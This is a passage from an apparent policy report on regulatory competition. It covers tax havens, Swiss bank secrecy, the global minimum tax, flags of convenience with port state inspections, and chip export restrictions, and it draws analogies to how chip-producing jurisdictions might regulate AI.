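Cause and effect are harder to establish, since the income from being a haven might itself pay for better government. Dharmapala and Hines tried to rule this out by using the origin of each country's legal system to predict its quality of government, and the effect persisted. But in the journal version (Dharmapala and Hines 2009), they called the result an association, which seems the safer word for a comparison at a single date. They also found that differences in tax rates influence American investment much more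 among well-governed countries than among badly governed ones, which would explain why badly governed countries rarely try to become havens.

Havens therefore seem to attract customers by being reliable as well as lenient. Few people would keep their savings in a place whose government might seize them. This resembles Delaware's position and suggests that customers will tolerate some regulation from a state they trust.

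### Whether havens harm other countries

Economists disagree about whether the revenue that large countries lose to havens leaves them worse off. Joel Slemrod and John Wilson called havens parasitic. *In praise of tax havens* (Hong and Smart, 2006) describes Slemrod and Wilson's model, in which governments can tax both wages and mobile capital, but people evade some of the tax on wages. In the model, havens make the capital tax easier to escape, so governments compete harder for investment, cut their rates and provide fewer public services.

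Hong and Smart reach the opposite conclusion with a similar model. In their model, the government can't distinguish multinationals from local firms, so it has to tax both at the same rate, although only the multinationals can invest elsewhere. A haven lets the multinationals escape part of the tax while local business owners still pay all of it.

Suppose investors need a return of 6 percent after tax, and the tax rate is 40 percent. An investment must then earn 10 percent before tax. If a multinational can finance half the investment with loans from a subsidiary in a haven, a pre-tax return of 8 percent is enough. The government could raise its tax rate to about 57 percent before the required return climbed back to 10 percent. It would collect more from local owners and pass the extra revenue on to workers, without driving any multinational away.

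Even in this model, governments should restrict some tax avoidance once the cost of arranging it is included. The model also has only one high-tax country and takes the haven's own tax rate as fixed, so it can't predict how a race between countries would end. Hong and Smart cite studies that found no decline in effective tax rates on new investment in rich countries up to the early 2000s. This fits their view better than Slemrod and Wilson's, but Hong and Smart concede that the part havens played is hard to determine.

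Offshore centres may also benefit bank customers. Rose and Spiegel (2006), in *Offshore Financial Centers*, compared 223 countries, 40 of them offshore centres, using data from 2001 and 2002. Banks competed less in countries farther from an offshore centre. An increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with a gap between lending and deposit rates that was 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points wider. Rose and Spiegel tentatively called the centres "symbionts", even though they also found that tax havens and money-laundering centres were much more likely than other places to be offshore centres. In their theoretical model, the overall effect on welfare was uncertain.

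For the haven's own decision, this dispute hardly matters. Its government collects the fees whether its neighbours gain or lose.

### The OECD's first campaign

In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, began a campaign against what it called harmful tax competition. It objected to secrecy, very low tax rates and tax breaks that a country gives foreigners but not its own residents. It also listed uncooperative havens. By 2004, 33 jurisdictions outside the OECD had promised to be more transparent and to exchange information, according to Dharmapala and Hines. Only Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands and Monaco still refused.

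Many of the promises were conditional on OECD members doing the same. This was clever, because Switzerland and Luxembourg were members and had no intention of giving up bank secrecy. The political scientist J. C. Sharman explains in *Havens in a Storm* (2006) how such small places held off such large ones. The havens complained in public that the OECD was violating their sovereignty and holding them to standards that its own members ignored. These complaints hurt the OECD because it depends on its reputation for impartial expertise.

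The havens also found allies in Washington, where conservative campaigners regarded low-tax islands as a useful check on high-tax governments. In 2001 the US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, withdrew American support for the campaign against low tax rates. After that, the campaign mainly sought the exchange of information. It is hard to know whether the havens' arguments would have succeeded without the change of government in the United States.

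### How Switzerland gave up bank secrecy

Switzerland is the closest parallel to a state whose international standing depends on a service it provides. A 1934 law made it a crime for Swiss bankers to reveal their clients' affairs. Secrecy attracted foreign wealth, and over the decades Swiss politicians came to defend it as part of the country's independence. In March 2008 the finance minister, Hans-Rudolf Merz, warned foreign critics that they would break their teeth on Swiss banking secrecy.

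Switzerland began to retreat from bank secrecy in 2009, under pressure from the United States. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, had admitted in 2008 that it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts, according to a US Senate inquiry cited by Johannesen and Zucman. American prosecutors threatened to indict the bank. A conviction could have ended UBS's business in the United States, and the Swiss government had only just rescued the bank in the financial crisis. In February 2009 UBS paid $780 million and handed over the names of about 250 clients, with the approval of the Swiss regulator. That August the Swiss government agreed to provide details of about 4,450 more accounts. A Swiss court blocked the transfer, so parliament made it lawful by approving the agreement in 2010.

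Congress then put every foreign bank under the same pressure. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 requires banks abroad to identify their American clients and report on them. If a bank refuses, the United States withholds 30 percent of certain payments, such as interest and dividends, that the bank receives from American sources. Nearly every international bank holds American securities or handles them for clients, so few could afford to refuse. Switzerland agreed in 2013 to apply the law.

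Wegelin, a Swiss private bank founded in 1741, had no branch in the United States, but American prosecutors could still reach it. It had taken on clients who were leaving UBS, and it relied on an account at UBS in Connecticut to make dollar payments. In 2012 the prosecutors indicted Wegelin and seized $16 million from that account. The bank pleaded guilty the following January and closed. About 80 other Swiss banks then disclosed what they had done for American clients and paid a total of more than $1.3 billion to avoid prosecution.

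Other governments wanted the same information, and Switzerland agreed to send it to them automatically each year, starting in 2018. Secrecy still protects Swiss residents from their own tax authorities, but most foreign clients have lost that protection.

Switzerland had strong reasons to keep its banking secrecy, since it brought in income and much of the country regarded it as a national inheritance. Switzerland also does not depend on American troops. It gave way to American pressure because its banks could not work without dollars, and only the United States could cut them off. Taiwan depends on the United States for chip-design software and weapons, so it would probably be in a weaker position than Switzerland was if the United States made a serious demand about AI.

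Switzerland remains one of the largest centres for managing foreigners' wealth even though its banking secrecy has ended. Clients evidently valued other things about it, such as its stable politics and currency, though some may have stayed because most rival centres were by then giving up secrecy too. A government can therefore overestimate how much of its business depends on a lenient rule.

### Where the money went

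In 2009 other havens had not yet changed their rules, and some depositors did move their money. That August, Switzerland agreed to give France bank information on request. Over the following months, someone secretly recorded one of France's richest people discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. The manager thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it back to France, and suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had promised France any information.

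The French treaty was part of a campaign by the G20 group of large economies. In April 2009, the G20 threatened sanctions against havens that did not sign at least 12 such treaties. Within five days every haven had agreed, and together they signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Nearly a third of these were between havens, and they counted towards the 12 even though they required almost no concessions.

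Johannesen and Zucman measured the effect using confidential quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements on how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens. The figures run from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that did not, before and after signing, and controlled for lasting differences between pairs and for trends common to all pairs.

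A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11 percent. Some of those deposits belong to companies with no reason to fear a treaty. If tax evaders own about half the total, their deposits fell by roughly 22 percent. Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2 percent in havens that still had no treaty with that country. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

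The havens that cooperated most lost business to those that cooperated least. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard, and its deposits fell by 15 percent between 2007 and 2011, while Cyprus signed two and its deposits rose by 60 percent. Across the havens, each extra treaty was associated with a 3.8 percent fall in deposits. This is a simple correlation across fewer than 20 places during a financial crisis, so it is less reliable than the comparison between pairs.

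This is an unusually direct measurement of regulatory flight. Cooperative havens did lose customers to lenient ones, but most of the money stayed where it was, even though it is easy to move. One possible reason is that the treaties were weak. A government had to name a particular taxpayer and have grounds for suspicion before it could request information, and the United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties. A stricter rule might have driven away many more depositors.

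Johannesen and Zucman conclude that a single agreement covering all havens would work better than treaties signed one by one. Under the 12-treaty rule, a haven did best by signing only the required 12 and attracting depositors from havens that signed more.

### How a blacklist works through banks

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and, since 2001, against the financing of terrorism. It publishes lists of countries whose rules fall short, but it can't fine anyone. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that the list works because banks treat a listed country as a greater risk and shift business away from it, which makes it costly for the country to leave its laws unchanged. Using data on when countries adopted laws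 against terrorist financing, she found that listing significantly increased adoption.

A government that worries about losing customers has a reason to tighten its rules, rather than loosen them, when those customers dislike lax regulation. But passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and a country may adopt the required text mainly to get off the list. A similar effect in AI would require buyers, lenders or insurers who see weak safety rules as a risk to themselves, and chip buyers have no obvious reason to care how Taiwan regulates AI models.

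### The global minimum tax

In 2021, more than 135 countries and territories accepted a plan, known as Pillar Two, under which multinationals with revenue above €750 million pay at least 15 percent tax in each place where they operate. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* (2026) explains that if a haven taxes a company's profits at less than 15 percent, the parent company pays a top-up to its own government. The haven can instead charge the top-up itself and keep the money.

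Suppose a German company earns $1 billion on an island that charges no tax. Germany can now collect $150 million of that. If the island introduces a 15 percent tax, the company still pays $150 million, but the island gets it. Since the island's zero rate no longer saves the company anything, the island has a strong reason to introduce the tax. The plan also avoids the weakness of the 2009 treaties, because a country that refuses to join mostly gives up revenue to other countries.

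The early results fit this reasoning. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report from October 2026 that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in revenue. Guernsey's treasury lead, Charles Parkinson, told the newspaper that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax. He has an interest in saying so, and John Vella of Oxford's Centre for Business Taxation thinks companies are still waiting to see how the rules settle. Havens may also start to compete through tax incentives. Even so, Guernsey has raised a tax that seemed incompatible with its business model, and most of the multinationals there have stayed so far.

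The United States did not accept the tax floor for its own companies. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied top-up taxes. In June the G7 agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from two of the main rules, on the grounds that American law already taxed them sufficiently, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Those rules let the parent company's government collect the top-up, or let other governments collect it if that government does not. The 147 members of the wider OECD-led group adopted the exemption in January 2026. Other countries can qualify, but RSM, an accounting network, reports that only the United States had done so at the time. A review is due by 2029, according to Skadden (2026), another law firm.

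American companies still have to pay the minimum taxes that havens themselves impose, as an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, explains. But the exemption changes the havens' incentives. If the island in the example abolished its 15 percent tax, the German company would pay Germany instead. An American company would owe no top-up to any foreign government under those two rules, only whatever the United States charged on foreign profits. The island could once again save American companies some tax by cutting its rate, although I know of no haven that has tried it.

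The other members accepted a weaker version of the plan rather than abandon it or keep the original and face American retaliation, and the European Union confirmed that the exemption applies under its own rules, according to Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026). Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, told the International Bar Association that the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. A minimum standard can evidently survive when the strongest state exempts its own companies, but it then binds other companies more tightly than the exempt ones. The same exemption would do more damage in AI, because most of the leading developers are American.

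American policy has also been inconsistent. The United States forced Switzerland to tighten its rules, but it helped low-tax islands escape OECD pressure in 2001 and resisted the minimum tax in 2025. It has never joined the system for automatically exchanging account information that Switzerland and most other financial centres adopted after FATCA. Small states that depend on the United States may therefore be strict on one subject and lenient on another, according to what Washington wants at the time.

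### From money to chips

Lenient rules are a large part of what a haven sells. If Guernsey taxed and reported like France, many of its customers would have no reason to be there. Taiwan sells chips, and a stricter AI law would not make the chips worse. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes the pressure to be lenient much weaker in Taiwan.

Bank deposits can also relocate much faster than chip production. A depositor can send money from Jersey to Hong Kong in seconds, although most of the response to the 2009 treaties came two quarters or more after signing. A chip factory takes years to build and cannot be moved afterwards. Havens also compete with one another for the same customers, whereas the suppliers of lithography, fabrication and memory do not.

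Places that host data centres look more like havens. The Tax Justice Network's *Tax competition and the race to the bottom* describes "data havens" that attract technology companies with weak privacy law, and some people expect AI developers to look for similar refuges. But a data centre ties up far more money in one place than a bank deposit does, so even these places should lose customers more slowly than Jersey did.

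The closest parallel between financial havens and chokepoint jurisdictions is their dependence on a larger power's network. The Swiss bank Wegelin had no office in the United States but was still subject to American law because its payments passed through Connecticut. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea similarly rely on American software and equipment. However, Switzerland could satisfy Washington by changing its law, and it kept its banks. Washington most wants Taiwan's chipmakers to build factories in Arizona, and a lenient AI law in Taiwan would do little to change that.

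## What do flags of convenience show?

A flag of convenience is the flag of a country with which a ship's owner has little other connection. A Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia, hire Filipino sailors and carry Saudi oil to Rotterdam, and Liberia will be responsible for the ship's safety throughout the voyage. Changing flag takes some paperwork and a fee, so shipowners can leave a strict country almost as easily as depositors can leave a strict haven. Ship safety probably suffered as a result for several decades. Then the largest registries improved a great deal, even though shipowners could still leave as easily as before.

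### How a ship gets its nationality

International law requires every merchant ship to register in a country, called its flag state. The flag state inspects the ship, certifies its equipment and crew, and issues its safety and pollution documents. On the high seas, other states normally have no authority over it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but doesn't define the term, so each country decides which ships to accept.

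Traditional registries mostly reserve their flags for ships with local owners or crews. Open registries accept foreign owners, tax them lightly or not at all, and let them hire sailors from anywhere. Cheaper crews are a large part of their appeal, but the established open registries also offer quick service and mortgage law that banks trust.

The three largest ship registries are all open. At the start of 2026, Liberia's fleet had a carrying capacity of 447 million deadweight tons, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption* (Schuler, 2026) puts the world fleet's capacity at 2.53 billion tons, which makes Liberia's share about 17.7 percent, Panama's 13.8 percent and the Marshall Islands' 12.6 percent. The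 largest shipowners are in Greece, China and Japan.

These shares don't make any of the three a chokepoint, because shipowners can switch registries quickly. Panama held first place for about thirty years before losing it to Liberia in 2023. In the first eight months of 2026 it lost another 15 percent of its tonnage and fell to third, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026). TSMC's customers could not switch suppliers nearly as fast.

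Registries earn little for their governments. allAfrica cites an estimate that Liberia will receive about $30 million in maritime revenue in 2026, which is less than 10 cents per gross ton in its fleet. (A US-based company runs the registry under Liberian supervision.) But the revenue is still more than $5 per person in a poor country, and if a Liberian-flagged tanker sinks off France, the oil pollutes France's coast rather than Liberia's.

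### The case for a race to the bottom

American owners began moving ships to Panama in the 1920s, after the United States introduced regular inspections and stronger protections for sailors. Liberia opened its registry in 1948 and had the world's largest fleet by the end of the 1960s. The ten largest open registries now hold about 55 percent of world tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

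Several of the worst oil spills of the period came from Liberian ships. The Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, and the Amoco Cadiz spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of crude oil off Brittany in 1978. These wrecks convinced coastal states that they could not leave safety to the flag state. Two wrecks don't prove that Liberia's ships were worse than others, since a country with so many tankers would have had accidents anyway.

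*Flags of Convenience*, by the campaign group Shipbreaking Platform, argues that open registries cause a race to the bottom. These registries compete by offering low taxes and fees and light regulation. Many have ratified the main safety and labour treaties but lack the money or the will to enforce them. An owner who dislikes a rule can also switch flags, a practice known as flag hopping. The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents sailors' unions, calls the outcome a "rush to the bottom".

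### Inspection in port

In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), which Canada and others later joined. A country has authority over any ship in its ports, whatever flag the ship flies. Under port state control, inspectors board foreign ships, check their certificates and look for defects. They detain dangerous ships until the owners repair them. They apply international safety treaties even to ships registered in countries that never ratified them, so an owner can't escape the treaties by registering a ship there.

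Port states have much better incentives than flag states. In the earlier model, h is larger for port states because a wreck would pollute their own coast, and e is small because a ship carrying oil to a refinery in Rotterdam has to go there.

Each year the Paris MoU places flags on a white, grey or black list according to three years of inspections. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) takes a detention rate of 7 percent as its yardstick and asks whether a flag's record differs from it by more than chance would explain. For a flag with N inspections, the two limits are

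black limit = Np + 0.5 + z√(Np(1 − p))

white limit = Np − 0.5 − z√(Np(1 − p))

where p is 0.07 and z is 1.645, the value for 95 percent confidence. A flag with more detentions than the black limit goes on the black list, one with fewer than the white limit goes on the white list, and the rest are grey. Flags with fewer than 30 inspections do not appear.

Panama's ships had 5,731 inspections between 2023 and 2025. At the 7 percent yardstick, inspectors would have detained about 401 of them. The margin on either side is 32.3 detentions (1.645 times the standard deviation of 19.3, plus 0.5), so the black limit is about 433 and the white limit is about 369. Inspectors detained Panamanian ships 338 times, which is below the white limit, so Panama is on the white list.

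The table shows how some other flags did, using the counts in the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
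| Greece | 544 | 15 | 2.8% | White |
| South Korea | 219 | 9 | 4.1% | Grey |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

South Korea is on the grey list despite having a lower detention rate than Panama, because its 219 inspections are too few to rule out luck. Cameroon would exceed the black limit even if the yardstick were 25 percent. But the ten black-listed flags account for only about 5 percent of the inspections used to compile the lists. Malta and the Bahamas, both open registries, do about as well as Greece.

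A bad flag costs an owner money because the lists help to determine how often inspectors board a ship. Inspectors visit high-risk ships roughly every six months and the lowest-risk ones every two or three years. If a detention costs an owner ten days' earnings at $30,000 a day, the expected loss is about $190,000 a year at Cameroon's detention rate with two inspections a year, and about $5,000 at the Marshall Islands' rate with one inspection every two years. A sound ship under Cameroon's flag would lose less than this, since the rate partly reflects the sort of ship that registers there, but it would still be inspected more often than under a better flag.

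Inspections seem to improve the ships inspected. Using Swedish records from 1996 to 2001, Cariou, Mejia and Wolff found in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* that inspectors reported 63 percent fewer deficiencies at a ship's next inspection. Some of that drop might have happened anyway, because a ship that does unusually badly once will tend to do better the next time.

Port inspectors also miss many of the ships that have serious incidents. According to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, more than 70 percent of the ships in such incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not had a port inspection in the same year. Sabine Knapp, one of the researchers, thinks that inspection authorities rely too much on a ship's flag and past detentions when they choose which ships to board.

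### Standards in the middle

In *Flagging Standards*, the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre (2006) concluded that open registries had not dragged standards down everywhere. Open registries came under pressure to raise their standards, while traditional maritime states lowered theirs somewhat by creating second registries with looser rules to keep their shipowners. The two groups were competing for "the middle ground".

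DeSombre's explanation is that low standards save shipowners money, but other states and organisations can exclude low-standard ships from the benefits of world trade. Port inspectors detain them, unions take action against ships that fail to meet international labour standards, and some governments refuse imports, such as fish, that ships obtained in breach of international agreements.

The records of individual flags since then mostly support her. Malta and Cyprus were on the Paris MoU's black list in the early 2000s, when both were applying to join the European Union and the EU was pressing them to improve. Inspectors now detain about 3 percent of the two flags' ships. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, found at most one possible weakness out of 19 in each of the five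 largest open registries. Shipowners are not neutral judges, but the port inspectors' figures agree with them. However, the magazine Hansa reports that detentions in the Paris MoU's ports rose again in 2025.

Panama's ship registry lost ships when it became stricter. In 2025 it stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, and it removed ships that were helping Iran evade sanctions. Louis Sola, then chairman of the US Federal Maritime Commission, praised these changes. Panama's fleet shrank by a "modest 1.9%", according to Lloyd's List, or by 3.9 percent on ISL's figures. By July 2026 Panama had returned from the Paris MoU's grey list to its white list, according to The Maritime Executive's *Panama Ship Registry Returns to Paris MoU “White List”*.

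The much larger loss of 2026 followed a dispute with China. Panama's Supreme Court cancelled a Hong Kong company's right to run two ports at the Panama Canal, and Chinese inspectors then began detaining far more Panamanian ships. China denied it was targeting Panama and said the ships had been involved in incidents with fishing vessels. The Maritime Executive's *FMC Chair Concerned China is Weaponizing Inspections of Panama-Flag Ships* describes an analysis that found many more owners than usual leaving Panama's registry about three months after detentions surged. Chinese owners were the largest group, and they chose the Bahamas and the Marshall Islands. Some Chinese leasing companies would finance new ships only if the owners gave up Panama's flag. The new age limit probably contributed to the decline, but Panama seems to have lost several times as much business from trouble with one large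 port state as it had from its own stricter rules.

Liberia's fleet has grown quickly, and its ships are 12.6 years old on average, compared with 19.5 for Panama's. Owners of modern ships want a flag that won't cause delays in port. A registry that lowered its standards would be selling these owners a worse product, as a bank does when its country is on the Financial Action Task Force's list.

### Whether inspected ships change flag

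Port authorities use a ship's flag to decide whether to inspect it, so an owner might change flag to avoid inspection. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (Cariou and Wolff, 2011) tests this with six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. It examines changes of flag and changes of classification society (a private company that certifies a ship's condition). A bivariate probit model estimates the probability of both changes together, which allows for unseen causes that make an owner more likely to do both.

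Cariou and Wolff found that ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and classification society, and that ships that had changed before were more likely to do it again. So regulatory flight does happen in shipping, but the worst ships are the most likely to leave. A registry that tightens its rules may lose mainly the customers who were damaging its reputation, which would help explain why Panama's stricter policy did it so little harm in 2025.

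The finding doesn't establish that inspections cause owners to leave. Old ships in poor condition also change hands often, and a new owner may prefer another flag for unrelated reasons. The influence can also run the other way, since a flag affects how often inspectors visit the ship. Fan, Luo and Yin warn in *Flag choice and Port State Control inspections* that studying either effect alone can bias the estimates, and they model the two together.

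### Insurers and classification societies

Classification societies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV set technical standards for hulls and machinery and check ships against them. Many flag states, especially small ones, also authorise these societies to carry out the inspections that treaties require. A ship's society can matter more than its flag in explaining whether port inspectors detain it. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, attributed 40 percent of what explains detentions to the ship's age, 31 percent to the organisation that certified it and 17 percent to the place of inspection, which leaves at most 12 percent for the flag.

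Owners pay the societies and can switch between them, so the societies, like registries, might compete by being lenient. The Paris MoU therefore ranks societies too. According to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*, a society needs at least 60 inspections over three years to appear in the ranking, and 31 qualified in 2025.

Insurers have a more direct reason to care about safety, because they pay when a ship sinks or spills oil. They normally insist that a reputable classification society has certified the ship. Ports require proof of insurance against oil pollution, and banks that lend against a ship want it insured. An owner who finds a lenient flag may therefore still have to satisfy an insurer. In this respect insurers resemble the investors in Winter's argument about company law.

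### Ships that avoid the ports

Port inspections and insurance requirements constrain only owners who need those ports and insurers. Western sanctions on Iranian and Russian oil have produced a "shadow fleet" of tankers, often old and with hidden owners, that carry the oil to buyers elsewhere. These ships have little reason to visit ports like Rotterdam, and many couldn't get mainstream insurance even if they wanted it.

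When reputable registries expelled such ships, some moved to weak registries and others sailed under invented registrations. *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance*, from the International Union of Marine Insurance (IUMI), attributes a steep rise in false flags between 2022 and 2025 to large purges by reputable registries and stricter enforcement of sanctions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, listed 470 falsely flagged ships at the end of 2025. By 25 November 2026 the number was 587, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026). Almost 40 countries have reported that someone was using their flag without permission.

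Some fraudsters run imitation registries with forged certificates. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* reports that the data company Windward has identified 22 fraudulent registries. In the second quarter of 2026, Windward tracked 275 tankers using them, about 90 percent of which were under Western sanctions. Even landlocked Zimbabwe and Kyrgyzstan have warned the IMO about ships falsely flying their flags. Cameroon has a real registry, but it grew so fast that the government, under international pressure, began removing ships.

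This evidence weakens the optimistic view of port control, though perhaps less than it first appears to. Falsely flagged ships make up about half a percent of the world's 115,655 merchant vessels, and most owners still want access to ordinary ports. But the ships that most need inspection may be deliberately avoiding it. Paris MoU inspectors rarely see the shadow fleet, so their figures cannot show how dangerous it is.

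The IMO has limited means of stopping them. It is developing guidelines on ship registration, but they will be voluntary, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). European states have begun to stop and detain falsely flagged tankers. A ship without a genuine nationality has no flag state to protect it from boarding on the high seas, so giving up a real flag is risky.

### What could serve as a port for AI

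Liberia's weak rules mattered less once the ports that ships registered in Liberia had to visit enforced their own rules. A lenient law in Taiwan or South Korea would likewise do less harm if AI developers also had to pass through places that enforced safety rules. Some writers already fear flags of convenience for AI, and whether those fears are justified depends partly on whether AI has an equivalent of ports, where other countries could enforce their rules.

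Consumer markets are the closest equivalent to ports. Regulators can examine each new version of a model that a developer wants to sell in Europe. Europeans would suffer some of the harm from a bad model, so their governments have a reason to check, and the Brussels effect might spread the resulting standard. However, a ship has to enter port to unload, while a developer can run a dangerous model inside its own company without selling it. A developer with enough customers elsewhere can also do without Europe's, as the shadow fleet does.

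Access to cloud computing has some of the same features. Developers need large data centres continuously for months, so a host jurisdiction could demand regular inspections and cut off a developer that failed them. But hosts compete, so a strict one would need its neighbours to be strict too. European ports face the same problem and have agreed on common inspections. Even so, Graziano, Cariou and colleagues (2017), in *Port state control inspections in the European Union*, found that member states differ significantly in how often they detect faults and detain ships.

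Port inspectors also have two advantages that AI regulators lack. First, they enforce detailed treaties on hulls, lifeboats and crews that most flag states have already accepted, while no comparable treaty defines a safe AI model. Second, they learn from many small failures. The current lists use more than 49,000 inspections, and the Paris MoU judges a flag only after at least 30. There are too few frontier developers to build up a similar statistical record. Letting some bad ships through is also tolerable when each wreck does limited damage, but a system with similar gaps would be much less tolerable if a single AI failure could be catastrophic.

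Every frontier developer depends on chip supply, much as shipowners depend on ports, but a chip supplier's leverage is more like a shipyard's because most of it ends at delivery. China, Japan and South Korea built 91 percent of the ship tonnage completed in 2025, according to UNCTAD. Shipbuilding is still much less concentrated than the production of advanced AI chips, which TSMC dominates, because three countries and many competing shipyards share the work. Yet even together, these countries have little say, as shipbuilders, over how owners run their ships. A ship may never return to the yard that built it, whereas it has to use ports throughout its working life. Taiwan likewise loses most of its hold over a chip once the chip is exported, unless the chip needs further approval to keep working. Because developers keep buying newer chips, Taiwan could still refuse their next order, but chances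 to do so come years apart, and a refusal wouldn't affect the chips a developer already has.

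## Do suppliers that restrict chip sales lose their customers?

A supplier that refuses an order may lose the customer as well as the sale. How often and how quickly that happens determines the share of customers that a rule drives away, which is e in the earlier model. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which supplies the world with chip designs and AI models and, like Taiwan, worries about losing its position. But American governments have usually restricted these exports to hold back a rival, so the resulting losses may be a weaker guide to the effects of a safety rule.

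### Satellites and chipmaking chemicals

American companies once built most of the world's commercial communications satellites. In 1999, after some of them had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, Congress put these satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for exporting weapons. Shipping an American satellite, or a European one with American parts, then required the State Department's permission. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, offered an "ITAR-free" satellite that had no controlled American parts, so customers could launch it cheaply on Chinese rockets.

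The American share of satellite manufacturing fell from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent in 2008, according to a widely quoted estimate. The Aerospace Industries Association, which wanted looser export rules, estimated a fall from nearly three-quarters in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005. The estimates differ so much partly because the market was tiny. If operators order 20 large satellites in a year, each contract is 5 percent of the market.

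Manufacturers blamed the rules for the decline. Sceptics answered that European firms had been improving before 1999, that the telecoms crash of 2001 hurt everyone, and that Thales sold only a handful of ITAR-free satellites. Thales stopped selling them in 2013 after learning that some supposedly unrestricted American parts were controlled. The United States moved most commercial satellites back to ordinary export rules in 2014. American firms probably lost some business because of the rules, but nobody has shown convincingly how much.

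Most of the customers who complained could still buy American satellites, but they disliked the delay, the paperwork and the doubt about whether the next licence would arrive. The satellite case is therefore closer than most cases to a supply condition, which also lets buyers purchase if they meet certain requirements.

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to ship three materials to South Korea. Two of them, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, are used to make chips. Photoresist is the coating onto which a lithography machine projects its pattern, and hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers. Japan cited security concerns, but many Koreans saw the requirement as punishment for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. In the first five months of that year, Japan had supplied about 92 percent of South Korea's photoresist imports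 and 44 percent of its hydrogen fluoride imports.

Japan granted licences, though slowly at first, and Korean chip factories kept running. Even so, Japan's share of Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell to about 13 percent in 2020, while Japan remained by far the largest foreign supplier of photoresist. Korean companies could learn to purify hydrogen fluoride within a year or so, but advanced photoresist is much harder to copy. As the theory predicts, customers left only where they could find a substitute.

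It is unclear how much of this Japan caused, because the South Korean government also spent heavily on domestic suppliers. Import figures can exaggerate Japanese companies' losses too. Samsung, for example, replaced some imports from Japan with photoresist from a Belgian plant partly owned by the Japanese firm JSR. The location of production matters for Taiwan, because an order that TSMC fills in Arizona doesn't strengthen the silicon shield, even though TSMC keeps the customer.

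### American chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the US rules restricting chip sales. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the policy as having expanded "in fits and starts".

| Date | Decision | Content |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on China | Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
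| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Eighteen close allies get preferential access to chips, arms-embargoed countries get almost none, and all others face caps. The rule also controls the weights (the learned numbers) of the most advanced closed models. |
| May 2025 | Withdrawal of that rule | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
| Summer 2025 | H20 permission | Nvidia may sell China the H20, a weakened chip, and pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. |
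| December 2025 | H200 permission | Nvidia may sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much better chip, for a 25 percent payment. |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Exporters need a licence to supply chips to data centres, anywhere, that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. |

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or software, including chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for advanced chips.

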